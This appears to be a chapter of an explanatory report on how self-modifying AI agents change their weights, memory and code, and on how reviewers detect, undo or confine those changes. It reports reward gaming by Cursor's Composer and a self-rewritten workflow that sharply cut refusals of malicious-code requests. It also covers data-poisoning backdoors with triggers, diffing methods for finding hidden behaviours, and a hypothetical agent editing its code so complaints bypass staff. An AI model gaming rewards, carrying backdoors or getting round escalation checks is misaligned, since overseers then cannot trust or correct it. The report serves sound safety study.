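L is the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when a chat prompt contains the trigger. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones. The similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, q, runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants a and c measure resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively, as numbers of imaginary counterexamples. Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration.

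With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, which raises L to about 76%. This is close to the observed 72%, but the match is little evidence for the formula because the constants were chosen for illustration. The formula does reproduce the general pattern, including that unrelated clean data (q = 0) doesn't help. It can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

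The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tasks in which the assistant exploits the grading rule and the system prompt asks it to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When the examples made up only a fifth of the training data and the rest were the model's own normal answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%, though it stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary assistant prompt. Replacing the normal answers with mathematics problems lowered the rate to 6.0%, so the effect again depended on how similar the clean data was to the exploit examples.

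The experiments used small models and deliberately poisoned data, but they show that testing each batch of training data separately is not enough. Suppose the retailer's overgenerous conversations all came through its mobile app. A model trained on them alone might show no clear change, but adding correctly handled conversations from the website could teach it to be generous only to app users. The auditors would have approved both batches, and a test using messages from the website would find nothing wrong.

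### Comparing the model before and after

Reviewers can also examine the model itself. If they have both versions, they can subtract one set of weights from the other and see exactly how each weight changed. For a LoRA adapter, the difference is exactly BA (times the constant). Working out what the changes mean is harder. Methods for doing this are called model diffing, and they compare the two versions' weights, activations (the numbers a model computes internally while reading a text) or outputs.

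Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare outputs. At each point in a text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. Their method calculates

Δ = ℓ_after − ℓ_before

where ℓ_before and ℓ_after are the scores that the old and new models give the same token after the same text. It does this at the first 30 positions of about a thousand ordinary web texts, notes the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and then lists the tokens it noted most often. A model that has trained on documents about baking tends to give "cake" a higher score even in texts about something else. If the retailer's model had become keener on refunds, the word "refund" might move up in articles about gardening.

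They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had given 52 odd beliefs about what AI graders prefer, and then trained to hide them. The method found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For instance, "chocolate" was near the top, and one of the beliefs was that graders prefer recipes with chocolate even where it makes no sense. This is a very good result for a single automatic pass, since some human auditing teams in earlier exercises failed at this problem after tens of hours.

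Diff Mining gives reviewers clues, but they still have to work out the behaviour. Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched words to them. An auditor who saw only "decimal" on the list would have had trouble guessing that the model believed graders prefer numbers with a decimal place. The choice of text also matters, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers came up only with Spanish or multilingual texts. A practical advantage is that reviewers don't need the weights, though they do need both versions' scores for the whole vocabulary.

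Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several methods on the same set of backdoors, which they planted in Qwen3.5-4B. The backdoors included a fixed reply, a habit of working a certain topic into answers, and compliance with harmful requests. Including variants designed to be harder to detect, there were twelve settings. Their best method takes the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, extracts the main directions of change, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. In 11 of the 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten.

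This is impressive for a method that works without access to the trigger or the training data. But the researchers needed to know the right word to compute the score, and they describe the score as a way to compare methods, not a detector. Someone examining a suspicious model would have to notice the important word among the others. Every method also failed on some backdoor or some attempt at concealment. Methods that compare outputs or activations depend on the backdoor leaving a trace when the model processes ordinary text, while methods that compare weights fail in different cases. It makes sense to use both kinds, since the main forms of concealment the researchers tested worked against one kind but not the other.

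For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false, because the harmless controls produced similar results. One method ranked the trigger highly whether or not it did anything, since both models had learned to process it. The retailer would face the same problem. "Refund" would probably stand out after any training on customer-service conversations, so the auditors should compare the new model with one trained on the same messages and correct replies.

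### Features, and differences that come from the tool

Some methods look for units larger than words by training a second, smaller network to describe a model's activations as a combination of features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. A version called a crosscoder learns features for two models together, so that researchers can look for those that belong to only one. Without searching specifically for politics or copyright, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports finding a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama3-8B-Instruct, and one for refusing copyrighted material in GPT-OSS-20B.

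It is harder to show that a feature came from a particular round of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new training data. Researchers start with a set of features for the old model and adjust it in three stages. They first use the old model reading the new data, then the new model reading the old data, and finally the new model reading the new data. A feature that appears only in the last stage probably came from the training.

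Even then, an apparent difference between two models can come partly from the tool. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment with artificial data in which the researchers knew which factors the two models shared. A difference often seen between shared and exclusive features appeared when the tool had 1,024 features for 700 factors, but disappeared when it had 4,096 features for 450 factors. An auditor who found a suspicious new feature in the retailer's model would do well to check whether it still appears when the tool has a different number of features.

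### Why reviewers still need to test behaviour

A simpler approach is to give both versions the same prompts and have a language model describe how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares this with a method based on features. Both methods identified a model with emergent misalignment by its harmful and risky advice, and both found undocumented differences between a preview and a stable release of Google's Gemini. Neither detected that a version of Gemma had learned to assume its user was a woman. They found only shorter, less detailed answers and occasional repetition, which were real side effects of the training. The assumption hardly ever showed in the 1,000 conversations the researchers had used as prompts.

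A retailer that tested its agent on a thousand ordinary messages could miss, in the same way, a change that appeared only when a customer mentioned leaving a review. Comparing the two versions' internals can suggest what to test. If "review" and "refund" both stood out in the comparison, the auditors could write complaints with and without a mention of reviews and count the refunds each version offered. That would show whether the words pointed to a real change in behaviour, at least for this kind of complaint.

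Reviewers don't always need the exact trigger to find a hidden behaviour. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with cheating on grading rules, a prompt that resembled the original produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the exact wording and 5.0% for the untrained model. The German backdoor was much more specific, and no name other than Michael set it off. Tests with varied prompts will catch some hidden behaviours and miss others, and a clean result is most informative about situations similar to the ones tested.

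When an agent keeps retraining itself, it also matters which old version reviewers compare it with. Safety declined gradually in Absolute-Zero, so comparing each day's model with the previous day's might never show a difference large enough to cause concern. The retailer should compare each new version with the last one its staff thoroughly tested and approved, even if that was months and many updates ago.

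## Undoing and confining changes to the weights

Suppose the retailer's auditors conclude that last week's training made the agent too generous, and its engineers want the old behaviour back. They can roll the weights back in full, but they usually can't precisely remove only selected changes. In their survey of June 2026, Lin and colleagues list irreversibility among the distinguishing properties of agents that retrain their own models. Their claim that changes to the weights, unlike changes to text, "cannot be precisely rolled back" is therefore too broad.

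### Restoring a saved copy

If the engineers kept a checkpoint from before the training, loading it gives them exactly the same model, down to the last digit.

An adapter like SEAL's makes this even easier. As long as it is in a separate file, the engineers can undo the change by not loading it. Once they merge it, by adding BA to the original matrix W and saving the sum, they need a copy of W to restore the original weights exactly. Subtracting BA from the sum comes very close, but some digits may differ because computers round the numbers they store.

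Restoring the saved weights is enough to bring back the old behaviour, but not always to resume training as before. Training programs also store running averages of recent adjustments, which influence the next ones, so a complete checkpoint includes these averages. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, points out that two models with equal weights can learn differently if the averages differ.

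Full rollback can discard a lot of useful learning. Shao and colleagues report that in Absolute-Zero, self-training almost stopped the smaller coding model from refusing to write malicious code, but also raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 54.0% to 72.6%. Restoring the original model would undo both changes. Choosing an intermediate checkpoint is also hard, because safety declined gradually, with no obvious last good version.

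### Why subtracting a lesson doesn't work

To keep the later lessons, the engineers would have to remove only the unwanted one. A model with a single weight, w, shows why this is hard. Suppose that w starts at 0 and that each lesson moves it halfway to a target:

new w = w + ½ × (target − w)

The first lesson has a target of 4 and the second a target of 10.

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Learn both lessons | 0 → 2 → 6 |
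| Learn both, then subtract the first change | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Learn only the second lesson | 0 → 5 |

The first lesson added 2 to w, but subtracting 2 at the end gives 4 instead of the 5 that w would have reached without that lesson. The second update depended on the first, because it moved w by 4 from 2 but would have moved it by 5 from 0. It therefore overwrote half of the first lesson, so only 1 of the original 2 was left to remove.

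In this example an engineer can work out that 1 is the right amount to subtract. In a real model, how much of a lesson remains depends on every later update to billions of weights. If the retailer merged an adapter containing the refund lesson in May and has trained the model every week since, subtracting that adapter in July would be the same mistake as subtracting 2.

A memory can depend on an earlier one in the same way, because an agent may read old notes while writing new ones. The engineers can at least find the later note and have the agent rewrite it without the earlier one, whereas a model's weights contain no separate entry for the second lesson.

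The order of the targets also matters. With the target of 10 first and 4 second, w ends at 4.5 instead of 6. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that this dependence on order is a problem for machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. The usual goal is a model that behaves as if it had trained only on the remaining data. Many methods that need little compute use only the data to be forgotten. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on that data, making the model less likely to produce the unwanted text.

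Yu and colleagues study two simple linear models that learn the same two datasets in opposite orders. If both then go through the same gradient ascent, the difference between their weights after t steps is

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ_0

Δ_0 is the difference before unlearning, I is the identity matrix, and M depends on the data to forget and the size of each step. Wherever M has an effect, each step multiplies the difference, so the models' predictions move apart exponentially. After enough steps, at most one model can be close to the ideal, so a procedure that ignores the order of training can't be right for both.

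They found a similar divergence in five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model on four datasets, with the safety data first, second, third or last, and then made it unlearn the safety data. The resulting loss of accuracy on school mathematics varied by over 20% depending on the order. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning made the least progress when the safety data had come last. This is inconvenient because engineers will often want to remove the most recent training, but in that case a full rollback also loses the least.

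### Replaying the training without the lesson

The proof doesn't cover methods that prepare for removal during the original training. Abdullah X built a system that prepares by recording the order of the training examples, the random seeds, the learning rates and the timing of each update. To remove some examples, the system loads the last checkpoint saved before the model saw any of them, then repeats the training from there, ignoring those examples. In the one-number case, it would go back to 0, skip the first lesson and arrive at 5.

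When X removed a random 5% of the training examples for Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, the replayed model matched a separate reference run in all 2,775,208,960 weights. Removing 400 of 4,000 examples in a test with Llama 3.2 1B also gave an exact match. So Lin and colleagues' claim is too strong even for selective removal, at least for small models on a single processor with the software held fixed. But the method only works if the model's developers kept the records it needs.

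It can also take a lot of computation. If 19 unwanted conversations are scattered at random through a training run, the first will on average come about a twentieth of the way in, so the system will have to repeat about 95% of the training.

Self-training agents pose a further problem because their later training examples may depend on the removed lesson. Suppose training on a self-edit about refunds in May made the retailer's model more generous, and the training material it wrote about late parcels in June reflected that generosity. A replay that skips the May self-edit would still train on the June material. To remove the lesson's influence, the agent would have to write that material again and possibly repeat the conversations behind it, which customers are unlikely to agree to.

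### Removed or merely hidden

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes exact unlearning as computationally infeasible for large language models, so most methods approximate it. The survey also distinguishes deleting knowledge from suppressing the behaviour that reveals it, and much of the recent evidence points to suppression.

A model can pass the standard tests of forgetting and still reveal what it was supposed to forget when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role, according to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). Further training can also bring the information back. In a test described in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), models that had supposedly forgotten some news articles quickly recovered the material when they were trained for 75 steps on a small part of it.

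Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that relearning easily reverses existing unlearning methods because they mostly alter the dominant components of a model's internal representations. Changes to minor components are harder to reverse, and a method that concentrates on them resisted relearning substantially better on three datasets. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge has gone.

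Researchers usually treat relearning as an attack, but an agent that keeps training might relearn by accident. A few new conversations with customers delighted by their refunds could revive a habit that the engineers thought they had removed. These studies mainly concern facts and texts, and a general habit may behave differently. Still, the retailer would be wise to test for needless refunds both immediately after the unlearning and after the next rounds of training.

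### Forgetting, and a gate to limit it

Models also lose lessons that nobody wanted to remove. Zweiger and colleagues had SEAL learn eight passages in a row and retested the model on the earlier ones after each self-edit. Accuracy on these gradually declined, without collapsing completely. SEAL had no mechanism for protecting old knowledge. An unwanted lesson might fade in the same way, but engineers can't choose which lessons fade or count on any of them disappearing.

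Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, add a gate that tests each new adapter before merging it. The gate compares the models with and without the adapter on questions about earlier passages. If the adapter does too much damage, the program shrinks it:

W′ = W + s × BA, with s between 0.1 and 1

The program searches for the largest s that keeps the damage within a set limit. If applying even a tenth of the adapter does more damage than that, the program rejects the edit.

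Damage can mean a drop in correct answers, a drop in the model's confidence in its own answers, or a shift in the probabilities it assigns to words (measured by KL divergence). Hoy and Celik ran each version of the gate 12 times, with eight passages per run, and compared the final model with the original.

| What the gate limits | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Drop in correct answers | +5.0 points |
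| Drop in confidence | +2.7 points |
| Shift in word probabilities | +1.9 points |
| Shift in word probabilities, stricter limit | −2.5 points |

The paper reports a cumulative improvement of 40% for its best result, but this is the sum of the gains from eight steps. Average accuracy rose from about 33.5% to 38.5%. The standard errors for individual steps are roughly five to ten points, so the ranking of the gates is uncertain. The paper reports no run without a gate, so it's impossible to tell how much forgetting the gates prevented. The last row does suggest that a stricter limit isn't automatically better, since the final model did worse than one that had learned nothing.

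In its best setting, the gate merged 43 adapters at full strength, shrank 41 and rejected none. Shrinking makes sense when a useful lesson interferes with old knowledge, but shrinking an adapter that contains the refund lesson would only make the agent somewhat less generous. The gate tests factual knowledge, not safety or business policy, so the retailer would have to add refund cases to the gate's test and reject any adapter that fails them.

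### Repairing the model with more training

If the retailer wants to keep the new skills, it can try to restore the old restraint through further training. Shao and colleagues did this with the smaller Absolute-Zero base model, whose rate of safe responses on HarmBench had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%. They trained it to favour the safer response in each of 1,000 pairs, and the rate rose to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

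HarmBench has 400 requests, so these figures correspond to 256, 238 and 251 safe responses. The repair recovered 13 of the 18 lost responses. A shortfall of five on one benchmark is weak evidence that full recovery is impossible, but a better score doesn't show that the rest of the old behaviour has returned. The repair also needed outside data and human supervision, which an agent that retrains itself is supposed to manage without.

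The amount of damage to repair depends partly on the training method. In a separate comparison by Shao and colleagues, the smaller Absolute-Zero coding model's safe rate fell from 70.5% to 63.5% after reinforcement learning. When they instead fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions from that process, its safe rate fell to 52.25%.

### Controlling who can train and what the training affects

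The weights are probably the easiest layer to lock. An agent can write a note with an ordinary file tool, but to retrain its model it needs suitable hardware, a training program and permission to put the new weights into use. An agent that runs on a model rented from an outside supplier can't alter the weights unless somebody gives it access to a training service. Permissions are a better safeguard than watching for heavy hardware use, because a single update can be quick. A full round of SEAL's reinforcement learning took about six hours on two powerful processors, but training on and testing a single self-edit took under a minute.

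Lin and colleagues define a self-evolving agent as one that decides both when and what to change. The retailer could separate these decisions by letting the agent queue proposed training material while an employee decides whether to start the training. The agent would lose some autonomy, but the employee could stop each update.

Separate adapters can limit which conversations an update affects. If the software loads one adapter for complaints and another for product advice, a lesson about refunds in the first doesn't affect the second. The engineers can also delete the complaints adapter without affecting the other, if both were trained on the same unchanged base model. If one was trained while the other was loaded, the problem from the one-number example returns.

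Abdullah X points to research systems that use a similar principle. SISA divides the training data among separate models, so deleting data requires retraining only the affected parts, and S3T isolates data in small components like adapters. As with separate memory stores, useful lessons from one part don't reach the others. A retailer with one adapter per customer would also have thousands of versions to test, and would probably do better with one adapter per type of task.

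Shao and colleagues recommend testing every change before it takes effect, labelling the checkpoints known to be safe, and checking that the rollback procedure works. The last step is easy to neglect, since engineers may not discover that a checkpoint is incomplete until they need it.

Even a successful rollback replaces only the copies that the retailer controls. If a company has published its weights, it can't recall the downloads. Xiao and colleagues warn that unlearning is especially fragile in models with published weights, because anyone who has the weights can try to train the unlearned knowledge back in. Other models may also have trained on the agent's conversations, and restoring the agent doesn't change what they learned. The checkpoints that the retailer keeps for rollback may also contain information it has promised to delete, as old versions of a memory may.

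### Learning from users several times a day

All these safeguards are easier to apply when updates are occasional and engineers can hold a new version back for days to test it. Some companies already update much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, a maker of programming software, trains its coding model Composer on its users' responses. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours.

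Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. Cursor's software turns users' responses into rewards, calculates new weights and runs automatic tests. If these show no significant decline, the new version goes into use. In a comparison on live users, this training increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The changes were modest, but the training used ordinary work instead of simulated tasks. Cursor has also reported a cycle of one and a half to two hours for Tab, its model for suggesting code, but that covers only releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step.

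Composer is only partly an example of self-modification, since Cursor's engineers design the rewards and run the training. But the model is trained on its own work, and it learned to exploit the rewards in two ways. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed the second problem when they saw the model making fewer edits, and they corrected the rewards in both cases.

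Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. That is plausible when the users are programmers, who notice when their code doesn't work. It is less reassuring for the retailer, because a customer has no reason to complain about a needless refund.

Frequent updates also complicate rollback. Cursor tries to train each version on data from that same version, so if a bad version passes the tests, its conversations are used to train the next one. To undo the fault, engineers would have to restore the old weights and discard those conversations so that the training program doesn't learn from them. At one update every five hours, a fault that takes a week to discover could have passed through more than thirty versions.

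Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Like separate adapters, these could prevent what the model learns from one company's programmers from affecting everyone else, but each version would need its own tests and checkpoints.

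## Changes to the agent's own program code

The scaffold determines what the model reads, which tools it can use and what happens to its output. An agent that edits its scaffold can change all of this at once. Suppose the retailer's scaffold passes every complaint about an order more than thirty days old to an employee, and the agent makes this edit while trying to raise its ratings:

```diff
- if days_since_delivery(order) > 30:
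+ if days_since_delivery(order) > 30 and not sounds_unhappy(message):
      send_to_staff(order, message)
```

Programmers call this a diff. The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign the new one. Unhappy customers with old orders now stay with the agent, which can offer them a refund. The program runs this line in every conversation, whereas the model might overlook a note about refunds.

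Programs that rewrite themselves are much older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules but depended heavily on its user to weed out the bad ones. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such proofs are impossible in practice, because a new tool that helps one model may confuse another. The system it describes tests each change instead.

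### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

The system starts with one simple coding agent. It has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing files or overwriting them. The weights of the model stay frozen throughout, so only the code around it changes. Each new agent comes about in five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The choice is random but favours agents with high scores and few offspring.
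2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, along with the test results. It then describes one improvement that should help with programming in general.
3. The parent receives this description as a programming task and makes the change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.
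5. The child joins the archive if its program runs and it can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solved only 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This gives the system a way out of dead ends. The line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench Verified included two changes that lowered the score.

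The run on SWE-bench Verified took 80 iterations over about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score on the full test from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the improvements were ones a programmer might have added, such as the ability to view selected lines of a file, to replace a piece of text without overwriting the rest, and to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

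Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit hampered all the later ones. When the original agent made every edit, the system still achieved more than half of the full gain. The agents' growing skill at editing themselves therefore seems to have helped, but much of the improvement came from trying many changes and keeping the good ones.

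The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run but 30.7% on the full test, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. The best agent's score probably fell because the system had picked it by its score on those 50 tasks, which favours agents that happened to do well on them. Anyone who approves a self-written improvement because of its test score should expect some of the gain to disappear on new tasks.

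SWE-bench Verified has since stopped being a useful test. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because some of its problems had appeared in training data and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The benchmark also leaves little room to show what a better scaffold can do. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 solved 75.2% of the tasks with only a tool for running commands, and 75.6% with an elaborate scaffold that another agent had developed.

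### A readable edit with an uncertain effect

Code is in some ways the easiest layer to inspect. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records each agent's ancestry, so an engineer can read the exact edits that produced it. Engineers have no comparable way to read a change to the weights.

The engineer still can't tell from the diff how the agent will behave, because much of a scaffold's code prepares text for a model or acts on what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues ran the original and evolved agents with different models and left the code alone:

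| Test and model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |

They conclude that the improvements carry over to other models, and the evolved agent did better in all four cases, but by very different amounts. On SWE-bench Verified, the same edits raised the score by 40.5 percentage points with one model and 10 with another. On Polyglot, where the agent had evolved with o3-mini, the edits added little more than one point with either Claude model.

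For the retailer, approval of an edit therefore holds only for the model the edit was tested with. If `sounds_unhappy` works by prompting the model, a new model might classify twice as many messages as unhappy, and twice as many late complaints would bypass the staff, even though the diff would be the same.

Lin and colleagues (a different group from the one whose survey called changes to the weights irreversible) measured how well an agent can predict the effects of its own edits. In their system, one agent edits a coding agent's program, prompt, skills and memory. With every edit, it must list the tasks it expects to fix and those it might break, and the next round of tests shows whether the list was right. The tests came from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

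| Prediction | Share of predictions that came true | Share of actual changes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edit would fix | 33.7% | 51.4% |
| The same, by random guessing | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edit would break | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| The same, by random guessing | 5.6% | 5.4% |

The agent foresaw about half of the fixes but only one in nine of the breakages. It had access to the code, detailed reports on earlier failures and its own reasons for the edit, which is more than most reviewers have. The experiment didn't include human programmers, who may be better at predicting these effects. But the result is a good reason not to accept an author's account of what an edit will do, even when the author correctly explains why it should help.

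Edits also interact, so their separate gains may not add up. Lin and colleagues took the memory, the tools and the middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) from the finished agent and added each separately to the original one. The gains were 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 percentage points, which sum to 11.1. The finished agent, which had all three and a new prompt, gained only 7.3. Several of the components made the agent check its work again at the end, and the repeated checks used up time on long tasks. A reviewer who approved each component on its own results would have expected a better agent. The reviewer would also have had a lot to read, since the tool for running commands had grown to 1,364 lines.

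### What Rice's theorem means for code review

Automatic code review also has a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever issues a late refund. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for all possible programs, which ones have it.

To see why, suppose someone built a checker that could always tell whether a program ever issues a late refund. Take any program P that has nothing to do with refunds, and add a line at the end that issues one. The new program issues a late refund exactly when P finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

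A retailer therefore can't buy a scanner that accepts every safe edit and rejects every unsafe one, but it doesn't need one. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible program, but an engineer can often prove that a particular program behaves correctly, especially if it is short and simple. A scanner can also reject whatever it can't prove safe, though it will then reject some good edits too. The retailer can also require its agent to write code in a restricted form that is easier to check. The theorem doesn't apply to the text of the code, so a tool can always find every line that contains the name `issue_refund`.

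The model is a bigger obstacle in practice, because a proof about the scaffold has to hold whatever the model writes. Some useful properties can still be proved. If the program checks the date and a staff signature before every payment, an engineer may be able to prove that no unsigned late refund gets through, even if the model tries to issue one in every conversation. No such proof can show that the agent offers refunds only to customers who deserve them. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SEVerA that puts formal guards around calls to a model and verifies that the agent's program meets its specification regardless of the model's weights.

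### Choosing the best of three answers

An edit can be short, readable and correct as code, and still make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues tested this with AFlow, a system that improves an agent's workflow, meaning the order in which its program calls the model and combines the answers. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B and started with a single call to the model for an answer. AFlow then tried changes for 20 rounds and kept those that improved the score on ordinary Python exercises. The winning workflow generated three answers and had the model pick the best.

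The agent refused 58 of 160 requests for malicious code (36.3%) before the change and 9 (5.6%) after it. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Neither the exercises nor the new step was related to malicious code.

Shao and colleagues attribute the problem to the step that picks the answer, which tends to prefer the more detailed one. In their example, one answer only printed messages that imitated a malicious program, while another communicated with an attacker's server. The agent chose the second because it was more complete.

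A rough calculation supports this explanation. If each of three answers independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the agent refuses only when all three are refusals, it will refuse 0.363³ of the requests, or 4.8%. That is close to the observed 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, which would push the rate above 4.8%. Adding an instruction to consider safety when choosing an answer raised refusals only to 13.1%. The choice of answer clearly matters, but the instruction didn't undo the effect of the extra attempts.

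The retailer could run into the same problem with an edit described as "write three replies and send the best one". If 20% of the agent's replies offer a needless refund, the chance that at least one of three does so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the agent then sends the reply most likely to please the customer, it would offer needless refunds in nearly half of all conversations, even though the model's rate per reply is still 20%.

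The best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also began making several attempts and choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour in their agents, but the benchmarks that guided the search measured only programming ability, so refusing less often would not have lowered an agent's score.

### Rewriting an assistant that people use

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves a small research agent on a benchmark. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea in *MOSS* to OpenClaw, the much larger scaffold involved in the deletion of Summer Yue's emails. They argue that an agent needs access to its code because changes to prompts, memory or skills can't repair a program that sends messages to the wrong place or runs its steps in the wrong order.

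MOSS bases its rewrites on failures in real conversations. It regularly scans recent conversations for poor results, and the agent can flag a conversation when its user is dissatisfied. A rewrite begins only after a start command, which the user can give through the agent. A separate coding agent then works through the collected examples in seven stages. It locates the fault, plans a repair, reviews the plan, writes the code, reviews the code, evaluates the new version and decides whether to stop or try again. Before the evaluation, MOSS runs the new version on the failed tasks in temporary containers, which are isolated copies of the agent's software environment. If the results are good enough, the agent tells the user, who decides whether to install the new version.

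Cai and colleagues tested this on four tasks that involved checking business records, such as finding late responses to support tickets. OpenClaw, running on DeepSeek V3.2, had been giving incomplete answers because it fetched several records with one command and then mixed them up. MOSS added 177 lines of code that blocked this kind of command and inserted a hint about how to fetch the records. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 after one round.

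This shows that the process works from start to finish, but it is weak evidence that the process makes agents better in general. The four test tasks were the ones MOSS had been trying to fix. Only one task's average score reached the pass mark of 0.75. It scored 0.90, while the Chinese version of the same task scored 0.46. The new version was also approved automatically, which skipped the user's decision.

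Cai and colleagues say an advantage of code is that it takes effect whether or not the model follows instructions. This is true of the rule that blocks the command, but the other half of their repair is a hint, which works only if the model reads it and acts on it.

The source of the examples is a more serious concern for the retailer. A customer who was correctly refused a refund may be dissatisfied, and the agent could flag that conversation as a failure. If the evaluator agreed, the next rewrite would be meant to fix the refusal. The retailer would also want an engineer, not the customer, to decide whether to install the new code.

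### Restoring the old program

Old versions of code are easy to keep. The Darwin Gödel Machine archives every working agent, so full rollback means running an earlier one. Lin and colleagues' system stores each edit separately and automatically reverts files when an edit doesn't have the intended effect. Individual edits can also be removed, unless later edits changed the same lines or depend on the removed code.

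MOSS automatically restores the previous version if a new one fails to start properly. For 90 seconds after the switch, it checks every five seconds that the new version is running and responding, and three good checks in a row make the switch permanent. These checks detect crashes, but a version that runs smoothly and issues refunds it shouldn't would pass them in about fifteen seconds.

Restoring the program also leaves the agent's data unchanged. MOSS keeps conversations, memory, passwords and settings outside the container so that users don't lose them when the program changes. If the retailer's new version spent a week recording how much refunds pleased unhappy customers, the restored version will still have those notes in its memory. It may also have trouble using data that the newer version stored in a different format.

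Sah and colleagues studied this problem with EvoUndo, a system that checks whether a change can be undone before accepting it. They look at everything an edit may leave behind in the scaffold's stored state, such as settings, registered tools, files and open network connections. Suppose an edit raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. Nobody can work out the old value from the new one, so the system has to record it beforehand. In general,

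restored state = u(m(s), w(s), r)

Here, s is the state before the change and m(s) is the state after it. w(s) is a record of old values taken before the change, r is a list of anything the change created, such as a network connection, and u is the program that undoes the change. The restored state must match s in other situations as well as the one for which the agent wrote the edit. EvoUndo tries each undo program on 10 starting states and then on two hidden sets of 20, and the program must succeed on at least 19 states in each hidden set.

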